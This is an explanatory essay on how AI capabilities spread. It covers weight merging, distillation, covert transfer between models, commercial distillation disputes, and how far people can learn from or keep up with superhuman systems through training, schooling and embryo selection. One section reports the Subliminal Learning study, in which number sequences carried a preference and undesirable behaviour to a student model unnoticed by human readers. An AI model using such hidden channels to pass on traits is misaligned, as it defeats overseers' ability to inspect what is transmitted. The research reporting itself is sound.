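Adding one skill from a model to a different model is much harder than copying the whole model. The simplest method is to average the two models' weights, but this usually fails if they were trained separately from the start. Suppose two small, working networks each have one unit that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, but in the opposite order. Averaging them position by position produces two units that each respond weakly to both animals.

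Averaging two models' weights can work when the models began with the same weights and shared the early part of their training, because their units still line up. Researchers have combined both image models and language models this way. Some people therefore expect future AIs to pass years of experience to all their copies instantly, but it is unclear how well merging would work at that scale. If thousands of copies keep learning in thousands of different jobs, their weights will drift apart, and merging them might erase some of what each has learned.

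Published methods spread more widely than weights because they don't depend on a shared starting point. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much developers now have in common. The researchers, at Apple and Oxford, trained their models on a public dataset, using other people's published techniques for stabilising training, representing word order and carrying settings over from small models to large ones. They then published a formula of their own for others to use. This is much closer to Hanson's community of developers than to Yudkowsky's incompatible minds. However, developers who copy a method still have to pay for training, and the leader can stop publishing.

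### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the form that Busbridge and colleagues study, training works like this:

1. The teacher reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The student does the same.
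3. A formula called the loss measures how badly the student's probabilities match the teacher's.
4. The training program changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss.
5. The process repeats for the next token, and for billions more.

If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's, the loss is

loss = −Σ p(a)·log q(a)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. For a given teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

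In ordinary training, p is 1 for the token that comes next in the text and 0 for all others. Suppose the text is "She poured a cup of tea", and the student gives the last word a 70% chance of being "tea", 10% "coffee" and 20% "water". Ordinary training raises the probability of "tea" because it is the next word in the text. If a teacher gives "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and "water" 10%, distillation instead lowers the student's probability for "tea" and raises it for "coffee". The student learns from one sentence that both drinks are likely, which it could otherwise learn only from many sentences.

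Researchers don't agree on why distillation works. Busbridge and colleagues mention several explanations, including that the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry useful information and that a teacher makes learning less noisy.

To distil a model this way, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company that sells access can withhold. The developer can instead ask the teacher questions, collect its written answers and train the student to predict them. The student gets less information from each token, but the developer needs only what a paying customer receives. The two models can also have completely different designs.

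### Limits on what a student can learn

To find out when distillation is worthwhile, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they gave students of many sizes the same six teachers. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teacher's size and the amount of text it had learned from. They then fitted a formula that estimates how well a student will predict text, with an error of about 1% or less.

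The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. A better teacher usually produced a better student, but past a certain point, further improvements in the teacher made the student worse, an effect researchers call the *capacity gap*. The teacher's predictions became harder for the student to imitate as the teacher improved. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed that developers could calculate the best teacher size from the size of the student they wanted.

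Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget was below a threshold, which was higher for larger students, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to train the student directly.

A follower that distils a leader's model meets the second condition automatically. For example, a student with one billion parameters might learn from 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with ten billion parameters that was trained on 200 billion. By the study's compute formula and a common approximation, training the teacher uses 82% of the total computing, running it for the student uses 14%, and training the student uses 4%. The leader has already paid for the teacher's training, though it can recover some of the money by charging for access.

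In a study of how well fairly small models predict ordinary text, ordinary training always caught up with distillation when given enough data and computing power. A leader that refuses to let others distil its models can therefore make followers spend more, but can't stop a rich follower from reaching the same level without distillation. The study's thresholds may not carry over to the skills that matter most for AI research.

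Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested a harder skill. They trained ten student models on written solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests. Some students learned from long solutions, in which the teacher reflects on its own steps, and others from short ones. In a separate comparison, the solutions came from either a teacher with 72 billion parameters or one with 3 billion. These are the results for students from the Qwen family of models:

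| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and larger students did better with long ones. Students from the Llama family showed the same pattern. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. The two smallest Qwen students did better with the small teacher, but the 3-billion student's scores with the two teachers differed by 0.3 points, which is less than the effect of a single problem on the shortest test, which has 30 problems.

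In the 3-billion row, the small teacher is the same model as the student, so the student learned hardly more from a teacher 24 times its size than from its own solutions. The 32-billion-parameter student gained 6.5 points from the larger teacher, and almost 14 points from long solutions compared with short ones.

Small models struggle partly because of how developers present the material. When Li and colleagues mixed long and short solutions in a ratio of one to four, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Small models that already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with advanced solutions. The researchers found that training mostly changed how often students used words such as "wait" and "but", which suggests that a student can pick up a teacher's style more easily than its skill.

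The results for large students matter more to the gap between AI systems than those for small ones. A company trying to keep up with the leader would not rely on a model with 3 billion parameters. Its models would probably be within a few times the size of the leader's, and students of that size gained the most from strong teachers in these experiments. The capacity gap would protect the leader mainly against followers with much less computing power.

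### Hidden signals and direct exchange

A teacher model's outputs can also contain information that no human reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

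The mathematics explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Its output on some input changes by about J·d, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student now takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

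d·(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the two models started with different weights, the teacher's change d has no particular meaning for the student, so the argument fails.

Most of the experiments transferred preferences and undesirable behaviour rather than skills. But in one, a small network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating a teacher network's outputs that were unrelated to digits. The two networks had started with the same weights, and the student's only training inputs were random noise. If this works for more complicated skills, it would help a company spread abilities among its own models, while rivals with different base models would have to rely on what the text openly contains.

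AI systems could also exchange their internal representations without turning them into text. Developers routinely connect an image-processing model to a language model, although Yudkowsky's apple example suggests that such exchanges should be very difficult. They train a small network to translate the image model's representations into a form the language model can use. The two large models keep most or all of what they learned before they were connected.

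While a transformer reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one language model's cache into another's format and combine the two caches. Pairs of models connected this way were roughly 3% to 5% more accurate than pairs in which one model sent the other a written message, and they answered about twice as fast.

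One model's internal representations can to some extent be translated into another's, but someone has to train the translator. Ten models would need 90 translators if each direction between each pair required its own. With a common format, they would need only 20, one into the format and one out of it for each model. Such a format would amount to the special language Yudkowsky imagined.

This method also requires access to the inside of both models, which companies don't give their rivals. It passes on what a model has worked out about one particular text, not the ability to work it out, so a follower gains no lasting skill from the leader. Direct exchange might still make a team of AI systems much better at working together.

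### Distillation of commercial models

Researchers have openly distilled commercial models for years. *Mixed Distillation Helps Smaller Language Model Better Reasoning* (2023), for example, describes small models trained on reasoning written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model whose weights are secret. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its solutions both in words and as short computer programs, and small models trained on both formats did better than those trained on only one. Customers can therefore transfer at least some of a closed model's reasoning ability using only the text it produces.

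In the best-documented large example, a company distilled its own model. DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. On a difficult American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems, and a student model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, solved 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, as it had trained R1, the model solved only 47%. A developer that is behind and has a limited budget may therefore get much further by imitating a strong reasoning model than by repeating the process that produced it.

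In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission, but it did not publish that evidence. The distilled versions of R1 are irrelevant to this accusation because they were trained on the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's own model.

Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based the allegations on its own records, which outsiders can't check, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

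If the figures are right, the scale is large enough to matter, since sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled versions of R1. But the figures are better evidence that rivals wanted Claude's abilities than that they obtained them. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies' models improved, because a developer might use the answers for many purposes, including testing, and might throw most of them away.

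Companies can make distillation harder while still selling access, by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the reasoning that comes before an answer. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its models' reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and it cited competitive advantage as one motive. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that hiding the reasoning is an effective defence against followers training large models, since the largest student models gained most from long written reasoning. A follower could still train on the final answers or have its own model reconstruct the missing steps.

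### Whether a student can match or pass its teacher

A student can surpass the teacher it learned from, although one that only imitates should at best match it. Busbridge and colleagues built this expectation into their formula by assuming that a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher exactly, but some of their real students predicted text better than their teachers did. The students in *Mixed Distillation Helps Smaller Language Model Better Reasoning* also outscored large language models on SVAMP, a test of simple arithmetic problems. A result on one narrow test shows little about ability in general.

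A developer can also improve on the teacher by keeping only its best answers. If a teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A developer who can recognise correct solutions can therefore train the student on correct solutions to nearly all such problems, even though the teacher usually fails at them. This works well for mathematics and programming, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where the developer might need months to find out which answer was best.

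Followers can learn from several teachers with different strengths and continue with their own training once imitation stops helping. Distillation can thus bring a follower close to the leader cheaply and leave the follower more money for its own research. To stay ahead of the leader, the follower would still need to do better or faster research than the leader does.

The premise that others can't acquire the leader's abilities quickly enough therefore looks weak if the leader sells access to its best model and its rivals have plenty of computing power. Rivals could learn much of what the model can do from its outputs, even if they use a different architecture and can't see its weights. The premise is stronger if rivals can run only much smaller models, and strongest if the leader doesn't release its best model, because then rivals have no outputs to learn from.

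In cases between these, the gap depends on whether copying speeds up along with progress, a question on which Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed. Distillation involves one delay that a rival can't shorten, because the leader decides how long to keep its best model to itself. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling access, and a rival needs another three months to collect answers and train on them. If the leader's software doubles in quality every four and a half months, this six-month lag makes it about 2.5 times as good as the rival's. If progress and the rival's part of the copying both become ten times as fast, but the leader still waits three months, the leader's software is about 160 times as good.

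## What people can learn from a more capable system

Developers can copy an AI system's weights or train one model on another's outputs, but nobody can do either with a human brain. People have to learn from a more capable system much as they learn from one another, by reading, asking questions and practising.

What people can learn from a more capable system depends on what they are trying to acquire. A chess program can show a player the best move in a position, which is a *result*. By studying many such moves, the player may learn to find similar ones in new positions, which is a *skill*. The player doesn't acquire the program's *cognitive capacity*, meaning general limits such as its speed, memory and learning rate. Someone who knows exactly how a program searches thousands of positions a second still can't search that fast. Education or brain training might raise a person's own capacity,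 but it wouldn't give them the program's.

### Results without the skill

People can often use or check a result that they couldn't have found. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes most people a while, but they can quickly check by hand that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

The same is now true of some research mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten AI-generated results that each solve or make substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the AI output needed to find the solutions would cost a customer roughly $2,000. In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, written by a model it had not made public. The Next Web reports that many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language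 that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow such a proof, only to read the definitions and the theorem and make sure that they state the intended claim. Without a formal proof, checking is much harder. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its attempts at ten research-level problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company also warned that the October results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematics there is usually nothing like Lean, so a result such as "this research direction is the most promising" may be easy to state and still take years to check.

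Mathematicians can learn from the proofs of the 722 theorems, but just accepting the theorems would not make anyone better at proving the next one. According to OpenAI, an AI-generated disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős had inspired further work by August. But a mathematician who studied one of the October manuscripts every working day would need almost three years to finish them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

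*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether people can learn a superhuman skill. The study used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's neural network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that helped explain why the program chose one plan over another, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information that was missing from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples. Because the concepts had no names, the researchers taught them through puzzles:

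1. A grandmaster tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations.
3. The grandmaster tried four new positions for each concept.

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest in the world. Three of them studied three concepts each, and the other studied four. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

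| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One concept involved attacking with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreating the bishop. The retreat seems to waste time, but the pawn move weakens the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The player who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four positions and two in the last four.

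The numbers are small, and the study had no control group, so some of the improvement could be because the second set of puzzles was easier. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

The researchers selected these concepts for being teachable, so we can't generalise from them to everything AlphaZero can do. Even with these concepts, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the puzzles after seeing the answers to similar ones. One player apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space and active pieces over material. The researchers thought this player might have needed more examples.

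Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero cannot transfer its computational capacity to people. AlphaZero can enter a complicated position because it can calculate what follows, whereas a person often does better with a slightly worse move that is easier to follow up. Some of the program's skill is therefore useful only to a player with similar capacity.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

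In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Over the following year or so, superhuman Go programs became available and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how the quality of professional play changed.

The study covered 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taken only from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own preferred move. If the chances were 52% and 55%, the human move was three percentage points worse.

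The quality of Go play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. On average, a familiar move lost about 0.6 fewer points than before. A novel move, meaning the first to make a game different from every earlier recorded game, lost about 1.1 fewer. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards. These differences are small for a single move, but they add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

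Memorising the programs' moves, which would be learning results rather than a skill, probably helped the players, but it can't be the whole explanation for their improvement. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and that those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended moves.

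The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't prove that AI caused the improvement, though the timing makes another explanation unlikely. Go professionals seem to have learned a real skill from programs that mostly couldn't explain their moves. The conditions were unusually good, since the rules never change and a player can get an accurate judgement of any move within seconds. Even so, the professionals remained much weaker than the programs.

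Chess players have also learned from computers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by about 11 points a year. By the usual formula, a player who gained 11 points would score about 51.6% against their earlier self. Most of the gains went to weaker players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat, so the people closest to the programs in ability did not catch up with them.

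### Limits on what people can take in

One limit is how fast people handle information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this rate at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, types two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

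Other activities give similar figures. The 2018 record holder for memorising a shuffled deck of cards studied it for 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Estimates range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 45 for reading and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough typical value. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, which excludes how hard a typist presses a key, since that doesn't change the text. The figure therefore leaves out most of what the brain does, including processing roughly a billion bits a second from the senses.

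The rate at which people take in information limits how many ideas they can learn, but does little to limit how good those ideas can be. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 50,000 years to take in as much data as a trillion-weight model contains, while a fast connection can copy the model in 27 minutes. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those bits are useless to a person and a valuable idea can be as short as "Germs cause disease", which is 19 characters long.

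The number of ideas matters if AI systems discover them faster and faster. Suppose a system discovers 100 useful ideas in its first year and doubles its output every year, while a person learns 100 a year. After five years, the system has discovered 3,100 ideas and the person knows 500 of them. Seven people could cover all 3,100 if they specialised. After 20 years, the system would have discovered about 105 million ideas, and covering them would take about 52,000 people.

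Humanity has enough researchers to divide up the work for a long time. But after 20 years, each specialist would know roughly one idea in 52,000, and they would have to combine their knowledge by talking and writing. Zheng and Meister report that speech conveys 39 bits of information a second across 17 languages. An AI system that had all the ideas in one model would not have this problem.

*Working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, is another limit. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, plus or minus two. Experts get around this limit by learning to treat a group of things as one item. A chess master may see a king and the pawns in front of it as one familiar arrangement, while a beginner sees four or five separate pieces.

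Paper and computers can store any number of items, but people can still only bring a few to mind at a time. Seven items form 21 pairs that might affect each other, and 30 items form 435. If an AI system's plan works because of how 30 things interact, a person can check the pairs one by one and still not see why the whole plan works. Grouping items in familiar ways would help, but people learn those groupings through years of practice, and an AI system that kept inventing new methods would keep making the groupings less useful.

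People also know many things that they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and riding a bicycle is the usual example. An AI system's knowledge may be similar, since AlphaZero produced no verbal explanations and the grandmasters had to learn from examples. A learner can acquire tacit knowledge from a teacher, but usually needs a lot of practice.

A very capable system could make that practice harder to get, because employers have little reason to let a trainee try a job that an AI system does better and more cheaply. Yao describes an earlier case from surgery, documented by Matthew Beane. When hospitals introduced surgical robots, the expert at the console could control the whole procedure, so trainees had less to do and the approved training methods stopped working.

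Finally, an AI system might use concepts that people don't have. Schut and colleagues think communicating such concepts may require a new language. The concepts they taught were related to familiar ideas, such as controlling space or recapturing a piece, even though AlphaZero combined those ideas in ways that broke the usual rules of good play. A concept without such connections would presumably be harder to learn. Their method might also miss it, because it searches only for concepts that the network represents fairly simply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but it can't show whether they can learn all of them.

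### Whether people could understand anything, given time

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that no explanation is beyond human understanding. An ordinary laptop can perform any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. In his view, a superhuman AI could think faster and remember more than a person, but people could still understand its explanations if they had enough time and used paper or computers to extend their memory.

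Deutsch argues that the limits of other apes are no guide to human limits, because humans create explanations and other apes don't. He therefore rejects the common reply that there may be things humans can't understand, just as chimpanzees can't understand physics.

The theory of computation implies that a person with enough paper could carry out every step of an AI system's calculations, but they could do so without necessarily understanding them. At one operation a second, they would also need about 63,000 years per token, because a model that uses all of its trillion weights performs about two trillion arithmetic operations for each token it writes.

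Deutsch's claim is about explanations, which are often much shorter than the search that led to them. A proof that took years of failed attempts may fit on ten pages. But some abilities may have no short explanation. AlphaZero's strength comes from millions of learned numbers combined with a search through many positions, and there may be no summary of it that would let a person play as well.

Even if every ability has an explanation that people could understand, they might not understand it soon enough. Suppose human experts need six months to understand each new method that an AI system develops. If the system replaces its methods every three years, the experts understand the current one most of the time. If it replaces them every three months, the experts never understand the current one, because each method is obsolete before they finish studying it.

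The capability gap could widen even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle. His argument assumes enough time and memory, and as the gap widens, people have less of both relative to the system they are trying to follow. He would answer that people can use technology to increase their own speed and memory. The disagreement is then about how much they can increase them and whether they can do so as quickly as AI improves.

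### When using AI reduces learning

People who use AI often want the work done more than they want to learn how to do it. Yao distinguishes between using AI as a substitute for practice, where it does the task, and as a complement, where it gives hints or explanations but the learner still does the work. Both can produce equally good work while the AI is available, so the difference in learning appears only when people have to work without it.

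The best-known experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, involved high school mathematics. As Yao summarises it, students with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on practice problems, but 17% lower grades on an exam without AI. Students who used an AI tutor that gave hints also got higher practice grades, without the same loss on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but this falls well short of showing that AI makes students learn faster.

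Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They gave 52 regular Python users two tasks that required an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference the paper gives as 17%, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

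The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
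| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These figures imply that the AI users averaged about 51%, and so that people without AI averaged in the high 60s. Those who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as people without an assistant, and took little more time than those who had it write everything. But the groups were tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked questions may have been more interested in learning.

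The difference between people with and without AI was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is an unfortunate skill to lose, since people who supervise AI-written code need it most.

How much people learn from AI may also depend on their experience. In a three-month experiment that Yao cites, patent lawyers drafted better documents with AI. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group, but the junior ones did no better on average. The juniors' results were more often either good or poor, which suggests that AI helped some of them learn but did the tasks that others would have learned from.

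Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to two major contests that ban AI, those who showed stronger signs improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was only about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the contests, the association was weaker and not statistically significant. One explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI select people who still practise. The study can't rule out that these people differed in other ways, such as talent or motivation.

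It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. The main evidence that they do comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

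A later trial in Norway did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved on the same measure from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but showed no clear lasting gain after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period.

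A moderate loss of skill would fit both studies' results, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), while the corresponding figure for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). However, the studies counted different kinds of growth. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but it used past records of only six doctors.

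Other people have kept what they learned from AI. In a call-centre study that Yao cites, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster when the assistant was down than before they got it. This is similar to what happened in Go, where professionals studied with programs but had to play without them.

Most of these experiments lasted from an hour to a few months, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that they don't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. It argues that company records of AI use show how people use their existing skills much better than they show whether people are forming new ones. If people did start to learn less, their AI-assisted work could keep improving for years before anyone noticed the decline.

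## Whether enhancement or AI assistance can keep people level

People who can't learn an AI system's skills quickly enough might still keep up with it by raising their own cognitive capacity or by working with AI.

### Training and schooling

Studies of enhancement usually report gains in IQ points. The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The scale ranks people against each other, so it doesn't show how much more someone at 130 can do than someone at 100, and there is no agreed way to extend it to AI systems. We therefore can't subtract an IQ gain from an AI's lead, but we can ask whether an enhancement method would take people beyond the existing human range.

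Cognitive training is the quickest method, taking only weeks, but it doesn't seem to raise general capacity. In a typical working-memory exercise, the player watches a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter three places earlier. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training. People got better at memory tasks that resembled the exercises, but when the control group also did some activity, the gains in reasoning, reading and arithmetic were close to zero. Sala and Gobet, in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition* (2019), found the same pattern for other kinds of training, including chess and music lessons, and attributed most of the apparent successes to weak study designs.

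School works better. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education adds one to five IQ points. The low estimate comes from comparing people who had the same earlier test scores but went on to get different amounts of education, and the high one from comparing children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off date. The estimate from laws that raised the school-leaving age was about two points.

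These gains take a year of each pupil's time and do nothing for adults who have already left school. They may also be partly gains in specific skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) had earlier found that education improved performance on particular parts of an IQ test more than it improved the general ability behind all of them.

According to *SRG 4*, another instalment of Grace's reading guide, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending. Suggested causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. If scores rose at that rate during a ten-year takeoff, people would gain about three points.

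### Choosing embryos

Genetic methods could in theory do much more. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and calculates a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos instead of one at random would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. The estimate comes from their simulation of ten million couples, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes. They assumed that siblings' scores vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 11.5 points.

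Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how much a clinic could raise IQ by selecting embryos with the polygenic scores available at the time. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real people whose cognitive abilities had been measured. Choosing the best of ten embryos raised expected IQ by about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, the typical number from one round of fertility treatment, raised it by about 2.5.

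Their model explains the difference. The average gain is proportional to

r·√(log n)

where n is the number of embryos and r is the correlation between the polygenic score and the trait. The square of r is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. For IQ, this was about 4%. In the same model, Shulman and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a score that explains 50%. They were estimating what selection could achieve with much better genetic knowledge, so the two results don't contradict each other.

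The formula also shows that using 1,000 embryos instead of ten would make the gain only 1.7 times as large. Better scores would help more. A score that explained four times as much variance would double the gain with ten embryos, to about 6 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic essay on genetic enhancement, also gives 6 points for ten embryos, and 11.5 for 200.

These averages come with a lot of uncertainty. Karavani and colleagues consider a hypothetical couple of average intelligence who choose from ten embryos using a much better genetic score than those of 2019. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

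The gains would also be smaller in practice. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen estimated that patients could expect less than one IQ point with the scores of 2016, after allowing for embryos that don't survive freezing, don't implant or end in miscarriage. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, says that scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because part of a score's success comes from predicting ancestry and the home parents provide, which siblings share. Companies offer embryo screening for some traits, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that it is not standard care and that professional societies have warned against using it for now.

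The delay is a bigger obstacle to keeping up with AI than the size of the gain. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will turn 20 in 2047 and might begin original research a few years later. A child conceived on the first day of a five-year takeoff would be four years old when it ended. The benefit would also reach few people at first. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use the procedure. If a tenth of births gained 2.5 points each, their generation's average would rise by a quarter of a point.

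*Iterated* embryo selection might produce gains far outside the current human range. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. A dozen rounds would then take up to six years, and the resulting child would need another two decades to grow up. Branwen expected the technology to be more than ten years away, which brings the total to about 36 years.

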